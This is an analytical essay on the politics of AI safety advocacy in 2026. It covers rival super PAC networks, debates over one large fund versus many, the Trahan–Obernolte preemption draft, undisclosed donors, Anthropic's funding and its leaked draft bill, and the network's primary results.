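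Tomorrow Together's 2026 ads support some of this, because they were mostly about subjects other than dangerous models, though they attacked a vote that safety advocates also opposed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that everyday fears about job loss, cyberattacks and surveillance may be what gets the larger risks onto the agenda. That is plausible for cyberattacks, where voters and safety researchers want much the same rules, but less so for jobs, since a law that discourages layoffs would not necessarily make any model safer.

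Leicht preferred narrow groups that could honestly speak for a constituency of their own. His model for such groups was Encode, a youth advocacy group that had worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

### Too much money for too few groups

By July 2026, Leicht's *The Flood* treated political money as unavoidable. Employees of the leading AI companies were about to become very rich as those companies went public, and many of them cared about AI safety. Leicht would have preferred campaign finance reform, but *Citizens United* still stood. He even saw a chance to improve a chaotic debate, since well-spent money could help the 2028 presidential candidates find something sensible to say about AI.

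The title refers to the Nile, whose floods fed Egypt only where people had dug channels for the water. A new safety donor in Washington would find few such channels for its money, because there are only a handful of advocacy groups and reputable super PACs, and most follow the same strategy. Anthropic faced the same shortage when it looked for a group to fund. The network that receives the first large gift also gains the connections and track record that attract the next one, which makes the problem worse.

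The donors disagree far more than the groups do. According to Leicht, some want companies to keep their most powerful models for internal use, while others think only gradual public release can make AI safe. Some would nationalize the companies. Some consider mass unemployment the most urgent problem, and others call it a distraction from technical safety. If no group shares a donor's views, the donor has to fund the one that comes closest, and the politician it supports may then settle for their own second-choice policy.

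Concentrated money is also easier to oppose. danieleth expected diminishing returns to favor Public First, but they would favor the industry once the safety side had the larger fund. Leicht's example was New York's 12th district, where both networks spent heavily and Bores still lost. Each network wants to prove that it can decide elections, so an endorsement by one gives the other a reason to enter the race.

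Leicht thought this rivalry was driving politicians away from the subject. Congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a position on AI, and some candidates refused to discuss it. The strategists who warned Democrats in September to avoid the subject fit Leicht's account, but they feared tech industry money in particular, and a large safety fund might reassure a candidate who shared that fear. The silence is therefore better evidence that politicians were avoiding AI than that safety spending was the reason.

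Leicht proposed "an AI safety PAC in every backyard", meaning independent groups with different politics. A Republican outside the party's mainstream might listen to a safety donor, unless that donor had roots in the Democratic establishment. A pro-technology moderate might accept rules for the most powerful models but would not want to be seen with the usual supporters of regulation. A left-wing populist might willingly discuss the risk of human extinction, but not with groups tied to AI companies. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so members of both parties would need reasons to support a bill that they could explain to their own voters.

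These groups would take time to build because they need a reputation in Washington, trusted senior staff and tested messages. Leicht advised future donors to find a few allies, write down the five things they care about and pledge money they don't yet have to suitable groups. Foundations could look for founders now and pay the early costs. The best political operatives won't take orders on tactics, and Leicht thought donors should accept that in return for wider influence.

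### The Trahan–Obernolte draft

Leicht's main evidence that the existing groups were too uniform was their response to a bill. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), it would cover companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable systems of its time.

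Those companies would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, and hire outside auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would also authorize $100 million a year for the center, up from $15 million, and let state attorneys general help enforce the rules.

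In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws on matters such as privacy and civil rights. Trahan told Hendrix that she would accept preemption only with "the strongest possible federal standard", and called the draft an opening bid. This is close in principle to Public First's position on preemption.

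Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the lobbying group that Carson leads, had started advertising against preemption in Trahan's district three days before the release. In *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, MacKenzie announced two ads that asked voters to call Trahan's office. Keller describes both ads in *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle*. One played "Amazing Grace" over headlines linking chatbots to a suicide and a school shooting. The other showed civil rights demonstrations from the 1960s, said "AI oligarchs" wanted to roll back civil rights, and accused Trahan of taking their side. Keller thought the six-figure campaign could do little except alienate an ally or warn others against working with Republicans.

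ARI's Carson said the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling (MacKenzie, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*). The group also argued that developing a model and using it can't be separated as neatly as the draft assumed. A company that puts someone else's model into an app usually can't see the training data or retrain the model. If a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm, only the developer can fully comply, so the rule in effect regulates development. A worker who suspects that hiring software discriminates may need training records to prove it. ARI wrote in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that it often celebrates incremental progress, but would not give up state powers for a framework without substantive requirements for model safety.

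Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who works mainly on severe risks and has no stake in the ad campaign, agreed with much of this criticism. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expected courts to look at what a state law does, not what the state calls it. They would almost certainly strike down Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and might strike down state laws on children's use of chatbots. Bullock worried more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as AI became more dangerous. The draft also left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate.

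But Bullock also criticized people who rejected the draft out of hand. Federal agencies can write detailed rules for audits, while Illinois, the only state that requires audits, lacks the capacity to do so. Without such rules, auditors paid by AI companies would compete to be the least troublesome. Bullock thought that replacing only the state laws on catastrophic risk with federal ones would be a very reasonable compromise, and that most of the safety community would support such a bill or stay neutral.

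ARI therefore had good reasons to oppose the draft's preemption clause, but the ads are harder to defend. Viewers would not have learned from them that the draft kept general civil rights laws or that it would have imposed safety rules on the largest companies. Carson was fairer in a Boston Globe op-ed, which Keller quotes, where he conceded that the draft "does not ban every state AI law". The ads also started before the draft was published, so they can't have been a response to its text.

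Leicht, who admits he likes the draft, doubted it would have passed anyway. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, also objected to its preemption clause, and the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and an independent asked Congress to remove the clause. ARI helped organize that letter, according to the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

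Leicht worried that other members of Congress who care about catastrophic risk but disagree with safety groups on copyright or state laws might now expect an attack ad for proposing a trade. Leicht blamed the alliances that had defeated the moratorium, in which safety groups joined with unions, child safety groups and populists. Most of these allies would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on frontier models, and Leicht warned that safety advocates could end up acting "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

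This account has two problems. First, the ads did not scare everyone off. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that a bipartisan bill with the draft's audits and transparency reports followed in July. Second, Encode, the group that Leicht had held up as a model in 2025, joined ARI's petition against preemption. Having many groups doesn't produce many strategies if they all reach the same conclusion, and here they may have done so because the clause was too broad.

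### Can AI safety avoid taking a party's side?

People who worry about AI risk have debated for years on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum how to keep their cause from becoming partisan. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* recommended staying out of existing culture-war disputes and not letting any one group become the symbolic owner of AI safety.

A 2026 LessWrong post, *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, proposes a stricter rule: safety advocates should keep quiet about every political issue except AI safety. It gives the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform, which makes people wonder how real the asteroid is. Advocates can’t avoid politics altogether, because they want governments to license companies and sign treaties. But the post argues that their organizations should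 endorse candidates only over AI safety, if at all, and should cultivate champions in both parties.

The author cited climate change as a warning. It also began with universal appeal, but industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes spent decades presenting it as a left-wing cause, and activists helped them by taking up other left-wing causes.

One commenter disagreed with the post, arguing that the left already wants to restrain AI companies and that, by shunning the left, safety-minded people had ended up working for those companies as "enablers". The author replied that much of the left considers AI a scam, which is nearly the opposite of believing it could end the world, and that Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn had shown real concern. Another commenter expected a split between nationalists and internationalists. The survey reported by Fox News did find voters split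 over working with other countries, but along party lines.

Other forum writers think advocates have little control over whether AI safety becomes partisan. They argue that parties take sides on an issue once voters care about it, and that a party that adopts a cause can at least pass laws when it wins. They are probably right about the general trend, but giving up on Republicans would hurt the cause now, while a Republican president can veto bills.

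The rule against second causes is also hard to apply to election spending. A group that needs allies has to talk about what they care about, and ARI would say that discrimination by AI systems is part of AI policy, not a second cause. Leicht's plan avoids this problem by giving up on a single neutral group. Each group could take any side on taxes or policing, as long as some group in every political camp wanted safety rules.

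### One large fund or many

*The Flood* includes the case for a single super PAC with one strategy. Supporters want it to identify the right source of political power and commit all its resources there. They expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation, and think no Democrat can succeed against unions, child safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once. A donor who dislikes that coalition might do better to give to another cause, such as mosquito nets.

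Leicht replied that this view overrates what additional money can do. Donors first have to make politicians care, by giving them a message that suits their voters and enough support to stick to it. They then have to get those politicians elected, which is much more expensive and uncertain. In Leicht's view, donors should therefore fund the first step in every political camp before putting more into the second. Leicht added that safety advocates had reasoned similarly when they predicted that Leading the Future would fail. They had argued that a candidate's position matters more than the money as voters come to care about AI.

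This is a good argument for spreading money across more politicians, but it doesn't show that more organizations should do the spending. Returns in a race diminish just as fast whether one fund pays for all the ads or four funds share the cost. A single network can also support many candidates. Public First, for example, planned to support 50 to 60.

A single network has more trouble winning the trust of people who dislike its other allies. Public First's separate party committees only partly solve this, because a Republican who looks up Defending Our Values will find that nearly all its money came from the nonprofit that also funds the network's Democratic ads. Carson also runs the group that campaigned against Trahan's draft alongside local chapters of the progressive group Indivisible. A conservative safety group with its own donors and staff would win Republicans' trust more easily.

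Leicht is less convincing on how separate funds would protect legislators. Suppose Leading the Future spends $8 million to defeat a legislator, about what it spent against Bores, and ten safety funds have $5 million each. To match it, two of them would have to spend most of their money within a few weeks, and each would have a reason to wait for the others. One fund with $50 million could promise help on its own. The operatives defend the Bores campaign by arguing that staying out would have given the industry a reputation for ending careers. Leicht acknowledges this argument but mostly answers that they should do better next time. The funds could agree in advance to share the costs, but that would recreate the single target Leicht wants to avoid.

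Another difficulty is that much of the new money would come from employees of a few AI companies. Leicht warned in 2025 that officials were tracing safety advocacy back to its funders and dismissing it, and several groups with the same donors would be easy to dismiss in the same way. Leicht thinks the groups would look less like an influence campaign if they disagreed openly. This is probably true, provided the donors really give up control.

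AI safety advocates seem to need a large common reserve to defend legislators and smaller, separate groups to persuade them. They moved only partway toward this arrangement in 2026. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together increased the number of funds, but Democratic organizers founded both.

### How to test Leicht's view

If Leicht is right, heavy spending by both networks in the same race should have achieved little. Eth also expected the money to cancel out, so that result would fit both views. But Eth and Carson expected other legislators to speak more freely, while Leicht expected them to avoid AI because they didn't want a similar fight in their own district. The statements and sponsored bills of members who never received AI money are therefore better evidence for choosing between these views than election results are.

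Leicht's view also implies that fewer members will propose compromises like Trahan's. The July bill is evidence against this, though it came from the same negotiation. ARI and its allies bet instead that they could get a better deal by waiting. They will be right if a later federal law has safety rules at least as strong as the draft's and leaves more state laws in place, and wrong if Congress passes nothing while AI systems become much more dangerous.

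Safety groups with unfamiliar politics should also attract less opposition spending per dollar than Public First does. Few such groups existed in 2026, and much of the money Leicht expected from AI company employees had not yet arrived, so the 2028 primaries will probably be the first good test.

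## The objections to undisclosed donors and to Anthropic's role

After beating Alex Bores, Micah Lasher blamed two AI companies for the spending on both sides. This was partly unfair to the Public First network, because Anthropic had barred it from using the company's donations in elections. But Public First could hardly correct him, since it won't disclose who paid for most of its ads. Critics object to this secrecy and also to an AI company financing a campaign about AI rules, an objection that disclosing every donor would not resolve.

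### Where did the $5.5 million come from?

In April 2026 Transformer used the super PACs' quarterly reports to show that unnamed donors were funding them. The reports listed at least $5.5 million from Public First Action, the network's nonprofit. The only disclosed donation to the nonprofit was Anthropic's $20 million. That money could not lawfully have gone to the super PACs, because Anthropic is a government contractor and a gift to a super PAC is election money. Anthropic's own restriction also ruled it out. At least $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, whom the public can't identify.

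The inference is sound if Public First Action kept to the restriction. But voters can't tell from it whether the money came from one billionaire or several hundred engineers, which matters a good deal for how they should judge the ads. If they look up who paid for a Jobs and Democracy ad, they mostly find the name of another organization that Brad Carson leads.

Judging by the transfers that Citation Needed lists, all but $50,000 of this money moved between February 17 and February 24, less than two weeks after Anthropic announced its first gift and just before the March primaries. The network may simply have been preparing for those races, but Anthropic's gift also made transfers of that size easier to justify under the tax rules because it paid for other work.

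Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy is not to comment on its donors. This is in tension with its platform, since its website lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI policy issues. Transformer conceded that transparency about AI models and transparency about donors serve different purposes. The first helps the public judge whether a product is dangerous, while the second guards against corruption, so a group can consistently want the first without caring much about the second. Still, both rest on the idea that outsiders shouldn't have to take an organization's word for what it is doing, and Public First would not accept a refusal to comment from an AI company.

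Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that using the nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard." The practice is standard, but that doesn't explain why a group that asks the AI industry for higher standards should settle for the usual ones itself.

A better defense is that some donors have good reasons to stay anonymous. Carson says the donors include OpenAI employees, who have an obvious reason not to be seen funding the opponents of a super PAC that their company's president helps pay for. Others may want a federal job someday. These reasons justify withholding names, but Public First Action could still publish how many people gave more than $1 million and how much came from each company's employees without exposing any individual.

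### Is Leading the Future more open?

The objection to undisclosed donors holds for money spent on candidates. Leading the Future's main donors gave directly to its super PACs, which by law must name them, so it is public that the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz supplied nearly all of the money. In April, according to Transformer, Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit it examined that was passing money to super PACs.

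Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, but in this case the super PAC funds the nonprofit, not the other way around. Transformer wrote that Build American AI almost certainly had additional donors it doesn't disclose. Viewers of its ads for a federal AI framework are therefore no better informed about who paid for them than viewers of Public First Action's ads for AI safeguards. But Build American AI, unlike Public First Action, is not its network's main tool for influencing elections.

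The industry network has been less open about where its money goes. The Intercept found that it routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and the public has as much right to know the recipients as the donors. Public First often accuses Leading the Future of hiding its real aims behind talk of a national standard. That criticism may be right, but it would be more persuasive if Public First disclosed its own donors.

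### Dream NYC and the Bores campaign

The donors to Dream NYC, the separate super PAC that supported Bores, were publicly known. Three people had given nearly all of the $402,510 it raised by the end of March, according to Transformer's tracker: Daniel Ziegler of Anthropic ($290,000), Dylan Mavrides of Jane Street ($100,000) and Elizabeth Wirsching ($12,500). But Transformer reported in April that a government accountability group had said Dream NYC's ties to the Bores campaign were close enough to raise concerns about potentially illegal coordination.

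The group later spent much more. Its independent expenditures were about $580,000 in early June, and a week later Dream NYC (2026) reported $1.67 million in a filing for a batch of mailers.

Two of the three parts of the FEC's test for coordination are easy to meet here, because an outside group paid for the material and it urged people to vote for Bores. The case would depend on the third part, the group's contact with the campaign, and shared friends and donors aren't enough to meet it. No formal complaint or ruling appears to have become public since April. FEC cases often take years, so that doesn't clear the group, but for now the allegation is only a concern that one watchdog raised.

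Campaigns can also legally guide super PACs by posting messages for them in a "red box" on their websites. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat whom the network supported, changed hers, according to The American Prospect. It attacked her opponent for benefiting from "more than a million dollars in dark money spending." The super PAC that then bought ads for Foushee gets most of its money from a nonprofit with undisclosed donors.

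### The case that Anthropic is buying friendly rules

The Prospect objected mainly to who benefited from the ads. The network was advertising for Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, two of the three co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI policy. The Prospect saw "at least the suggestion of a conflict of interest," because it believed that one of the companies the commission might regulate was helping to pay for the ads.

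The article appeared before Anthropic disclosed the restriction on its gift. Under that restriction, the gift can't have paid for the Foushee ads, which a super PAC bought. But the nonprofit spent $300,000 on the Gottheimer ads and ran them as issue advertising, and Anthropic's money may well have helped pay for them. Gottheimer is therefore the better example of the conflict. It is hard to see what Anthropic gained, though, because in June the commission's co-chairs rejected the Trahan–Obernolte draft, whose approach to state laws was close to that of a bill Anthropic later drafted.

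*AI Is the New AIPAC* (Andrabi, 2026), published in The Nation, makes the broader argument that each AI company presents itself as the good one, but all of them oppose candidates who promise to take on the industry. In the clearest example, Foushee's opponent, Nida Allam, wanted a federal ban on new data centers and Foushee did not, and none of the ads for Foushee mentioned AI. Andrabi works for Justice Democrats, which had backed Allam, and the article treats the super PAC as simply Anthropic's. The point about data centers still holds, because Anthropic needs enormous computing power and the platform of a network it helps fund includes no limits on building more data centers.

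Molly White's Citation Needed profile of the network reports critics' suspicion that Anthropic "is simply pushing policies that would benefit its business." *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) presents a version from the right, arguing that Anthropic needs the AI market to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate, and that regulation helps keep others out. The theories from the left and the right conflict somewhat, because rules too weak to bother Anthropic would hardly keep out a serious competitor.

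### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic says it donated because the technology was moving too fast. When it announced its second donation, it cited one of its own models, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. It argued that governments need time to build the capacity to deal with such systems, and described the donation as a way to draw more attention to the debate.

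Anthropic's restriction on its gifts is a good answer to the claim that it buys campaign ads, but a weaker answer to the charge of self-interest. A company that wanted favorable rules would willingly fund lobbying and public education, which the restriction allows. The restriction also doesn't cover personal gifts, such as the $1 million that chief executive Dario Amodei gave, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Anthropic's employees generally own shares in the company, so their donations aren't independent of its interests either.

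Amodei has since been more direct about the purpose of the gifts. In a post on X on December 7, available in Chinese translation in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he listed the company's main policy efforts of 2025 and 2026. One was funding opposition to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Amodei clearly saw the gifts as part of the fight over elections, though they may have obeyed every restriction.

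### Which policies would cost Anthropic money?

Motives are hard to prove, so it helps to ask what each policy would do to the company.

Transparency laws would require little change from Anthropic. When it endorsed California's SB 53, the company said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other leading developers already followed. It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as publishing similar material, so these laws don't give it much of an advantage over its closest rivals. They would burden a large developer that publishes less, but they exempt small companies, so they would do little to keep newcomers out, at least until the newcomers grow.

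Export controls are the part of the platform that most obviously helps Anthropic's business. They restrict its Chinese competitors and might leave more chips for American buyers. Anthropic also wants action against "distillation attacks," in which a rival trains its model on the output of a better one. Such action would protect Anthropic's product and, if the government's fears about China are right, American security too.

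Rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks could also favor Anthropic, depending on how Congress wrote them. Strict rules would be much harder to meet for a developer that lets anyone download its model, because it can't add filters or withdraw the model the way a company that sells access can.

The network's defense of state laws goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, since one federal law would be cheaper to follow. Mandatory testing would also cost the company money. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with other large tech firms over a proposal to require independent evaluations for catastrophic risk every four months. In his post, Amodei lists Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic had pushed for bills stronger than SB 53.

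In July, Anthropic proposed letting the government block the release of a dangerous model, which goes beyond the network's platform. This measure would cost developers the most, because a blocked model earns nothing while its developer keeps paying for computing and staff. If profit were Anthropic's real motive, one would expect it to readily support transparency and export controls but to compromise on blocking and state laws when legal text was drafted.

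### The bill that leaked in October

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would allow a model to be blocked only if there were a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

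Even then, the Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and neither could state legislatures or courts on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than under existing law.

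The draft would also have replaced state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, such as those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but not child safety or civil rights laws. Hashim found its preemption mostly similar to that of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte had introduced in July. But the FRONTIER Act set standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would have let them certify themselves and take payment from the company they were checking, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours, but Commerce could never set standards for their work. Charlie Bullock objected that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest and cheapest audits.

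So the draft was weak on the two policies that would cost Anthropic most. Hashim, who edits Transformer, concluded that business interests had won out over the company's safety concerns. That is a fair reading, but the draft also contained rules that would cost Anthropic money. Hashim thought the draft's provisions on company security, loss of control over a model and automated AI research were better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

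Hashim also offers another plausible explanation, that Anthropic feared the government. The Trump administration had clashed with the company and had already blocked its Fable 5 model "in a terrible ad hoc fashion," according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). After that experience, a company might want a judge involved even if it cared only about safety. Mowshowitz instead concluded that the government needs a formal power to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

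### How Anthropic defended the draft

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's first response, that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, then gave a longer reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Cimino said the thresholds came from California law and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. But he agreed to revise the preemption language, which was supposed to be "narrow, even scalpel-like," so that states would clearly keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators.

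Cimino compared the court procedure to emergency rules for dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that those rules let the government get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He added that a bad workplace can be fixed after an accident, while some AI accidents might do permanent harm.

In December Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes. The company had packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and the preemption clause was too broad. Amodei had not read the draft, and said this was because it was a quick attempt to put existing proposals into legal language for offices that had asked for it. Amodei said that a serious effort to pass a law would have meant reading every word twice, as with California's SB 1047 in 2024. This explanation is believable but not very reassuring, because congressional staff who received the text had no way of knowing that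 the company's chief executive hadn't read it.

Responding to the charge of self-interest, Amodei admitted that Anthropic isn't unbiased but asked critics not to dismiss its views automatically. Amodei gave the court procedure as an example, arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models can be careless and may approve too much, whereas one that has to justify itself to a judge has to be rigorous. This argument may have some merit, but it only supports involving a court. It doesn't explain why the court should give no deference to the agency's experts or be told to consider only the downsides of blocking a model.

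Amodei also made promises that others can check. He said Anthropic will support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, waiting periods before AI systems help build their successors, and the power to block unsafe models. Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states may exceed. If the company backs bills with those features in 2027, the October draft will look more like sloppy work than Anthropic's real position.

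### Where did Public First stand?

The network does not appear to have taken a public position on Anthropic's draft. The closest evidence of its view is from June, when Carson, speaking for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said in MacKenzie's statement on the Trahan–Obernolte draft that tying state lawmakers' hands "would be a generational mistake." Anthropic's draft handled state laws much like the bill that grew out of Trahan's draft, so Carson's objection should also apply to Anthropic's.

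This counts against the idea that Carson takes instructions from Anthropic. So does the reaction of Bores, the candidate the network spent the most on, whom Hashim cites as a critic of the draft. But ARI paid for attack ads in Trahan's district over her draft, and neither it nor the network seems to have done anything comparable when the largest known donor circulated a bill with similar preemption and weaker safeguards. Perhaps they objected in private, or were busy with an election less than three weeks away. A public statement would have taken little effort and been the best available evidence that a $40 million donation doesn't stop them from criticizing the donor.

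### Does the network fund people who care about AI safety?

Some critics who share the network's goals think it picks the wrong candidates. A commenter on Transformer's April article, who linked to a post on the newsletter One Thousand Means, accused Public First Action of funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans. The commenter also said that spending in divisive Democratic primaries was alienating possible allies on the left.

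The first charge doesn't fit the network's earliest Republican choices, since Pete Ricketts had worked on chip controls and Marsha Blackburn had defended state AI laws. The charge is harder to dismiss for some later choices. According to Citation Needed, the five Republicans who had received the most support by October were Carlos De La Cruz of Texas ($1.5 million), Celeste Maloy of Utah ($1 million), Rhett Marques of Alabama ($960,000), Scott Singer of Florida ($857,000) and Kevin Hern of Oklahoma ($808,000).

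Maloy and Hern were in the House in May 2025, when all but a handful of Republicans cast the budget vote that Tomorrow Together later used in its attack ads. That vote is weak evidence of a member's views on AI, so supporting Maloy and Hern could be reasonable if they had since committed to something better. The other three had never served in Congress, so they had no voting record there. Public First could answer the criticism by showing what each of the five candidates had promised on preemption before it bought ads for them.

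## What the money did in the primaries

The Public First network spent about $24.9 million on 12 party primaries in 2026. About 60% of that supported Alex Bores, who lost. The sums below come from Transformer's tracker as of December 1.

| Candidate | Primary | Network's spending | Industry network's spending | Competitive? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D) | New York 12th | $15.0 million | About $8 million against | Yes | Lost |
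| Valerie Foushee (D), incumbent | North Carolina 4th | $1.6 million | None known | Yes | Won by 1 point |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th | $1.6 million, including $740,000 against Daniel Franzese | None known | Probably | Not confirmed |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas 35th | $1.5 million | None known | Yes | Won runoff, 58% to 42% |
| Celeste Maloy (R), incumbent | Utah 3rd | $1.0 million | None known | Unclear | Not confirmed |
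| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama House seat | $960,000 | None known | Unclear | Not confirmed |
| Kevin Hern (R) | Oklahoma Senate | $808,000 | None known | Unclear | Not confirmed |
| John Cowan (R) | Georgia 11th | $759,000 | None known | Unclear | Reached a runoff; final result not confirmed |
| Alex Mealer (R) | Texas 9th | $734,000, including $98,000 against Briscoe Cain | None known | No | Won runoff with 69% |
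| Colin Allred (D) | Texas 33rd | $400,000 | None known | Somewhat | Won runoff, 54% to 46% |
| Bob Brooks (D) | Pennsylvania 7th | $263,000 | None known | Unclear | Not confirmed |
| Pete Ricketts (R), incumbent | Nebraska Senate | $263,000 | None known | Unclear | Not confirmed |

The table excludes about $268,000 that the network spent on Mealer after the runoff. It also excludes the campaigns for Democrat Brian Poindexter and against Republican Gabriel Evans, which, judging by Citation Needed's October totals, came after the primaries.

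The network's candidates won four of the five primaries with confirmed results, and the industry did not spend against them in any of those four. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, said New York's was the only race so far in which both sides had fought (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

### Why four wins in five says little

Like Fairshake, the network may owe much of its record to backing candidates who would have won anyway. Suppose a super PAC enters ten primaries. Its candidates already have a 90% chance of winning in eight of them and a 50% chance in the other two. If its ads have no effect, it can expect 8.2 wins. If they raise its candidates' chances in the two even races to 60%, it can expect 8.4, a difference too small to detect in a single election year.

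Bores was the clearest underdog, but many of the network's other candidates had an advantage before its money arrived. Foushee, Maloy and Ricketts already held their seats, and Kovacevich noted that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. De La Cruz and Mealer had President Trump's endorsement. Allred had won the first round by nearly 11 points.

Backing likely winners can still be a sensible use of money. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told The Texas Tribune that candidates typically notice who spends on their behalf, and a safe incumbent can return the favor as well as a vulnerable one can. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, described the AI groups' strategy as electing "kindred spirits" instead of converting opponents. If that is the aim, a group's success depends mainly on whether the candidates it backs share its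 views, which a win rate doesn't measure.

Leading the Future's record has the same weakness. By spring it was claiming victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, according to Fox News, and expanding into more reliably Republican districts.

The two networks' results in Texas show how little these win records mean. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $748,000 on Chris Gober, $579,000 on Tom Sell, $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann and $129,000 on Jace Yarbrough before they became nominees, according to Transformer. Public First supported De La Cruz, Mealer and Allred, who also won their nominations. The two networks disagree about AI regulation, but both could have perfect records in Texas because they never entered the same primary.

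### How the Republican arm chose its candidates in Texas

Chris Stewart told the Deseret News (2026) that Defending Our Values, the network's Republican committee, interviews candidates about AI before endorsing them. He said Maloy, who had been his chief legal counsel in Congress and later won his seat, went through the same interview as everyone else. Her opponent, Phil Lyman, described the support for her as an AI company's attempt to influence its own regulation. Maloy had some record on AI, having acted as a go-between for Utah legislators and the White House after the administration blocked a state bill on AI risk disclosures.

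In Texas, the committee's spending closely followed Trump's endorsements. Trump had endorsed both De La Cruz and Mealer by February 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Backs Candidates in Multiple Texas Congressional Races* (2026). The committee reported its first spending on Mealer on February 19 and on De La Cruz the next day, according to Transformer's log. It may have interviewed both candidates long before then, but the dates suggest that it either waited for Trump's endorsements or welcomed them.

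De La Cruz's position on AI fit the network's platform fairly well. On his website, he supported AI development but also called for stronger export controls on chips and better security at AI labs. The network's support for Mealer is harder to explain. She told The Texas Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and would help turn Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a minimally burdensome national standard. Perhaps Mealer made stronger commitments in private, but Leading the Future could have endorsed her public statement, which was close to the position the network was formed to oppose.

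Mealer also needed the network's help least and would almost certainly have won without it. She had finished first among nine candidates in March, outspent state representative Briscoe Cain three to one, and had the support of House Republican leaders, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The Club for Growth, a conservative group, and an affiliate spent more than $1.1 million to help her, and a super PAC funded by Republican megadonors spent another $370,000 on ads attacking Cain. Cain's only outside ally spent about $85,000. Mealer won with 68.6% of the vote, according to Houston Press (2026).

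De La Cruz's race was closer. John Lujan, a state representative, led the first round by about five points, according to Ballotpedia. The network spent almost $480,000 before that vote and about $1 million more before the May 26 runoff. De La Cruz won the runoff by 18,827 votes to 13,837, according to KSAT's *ELECTION RESULTS* (2026).

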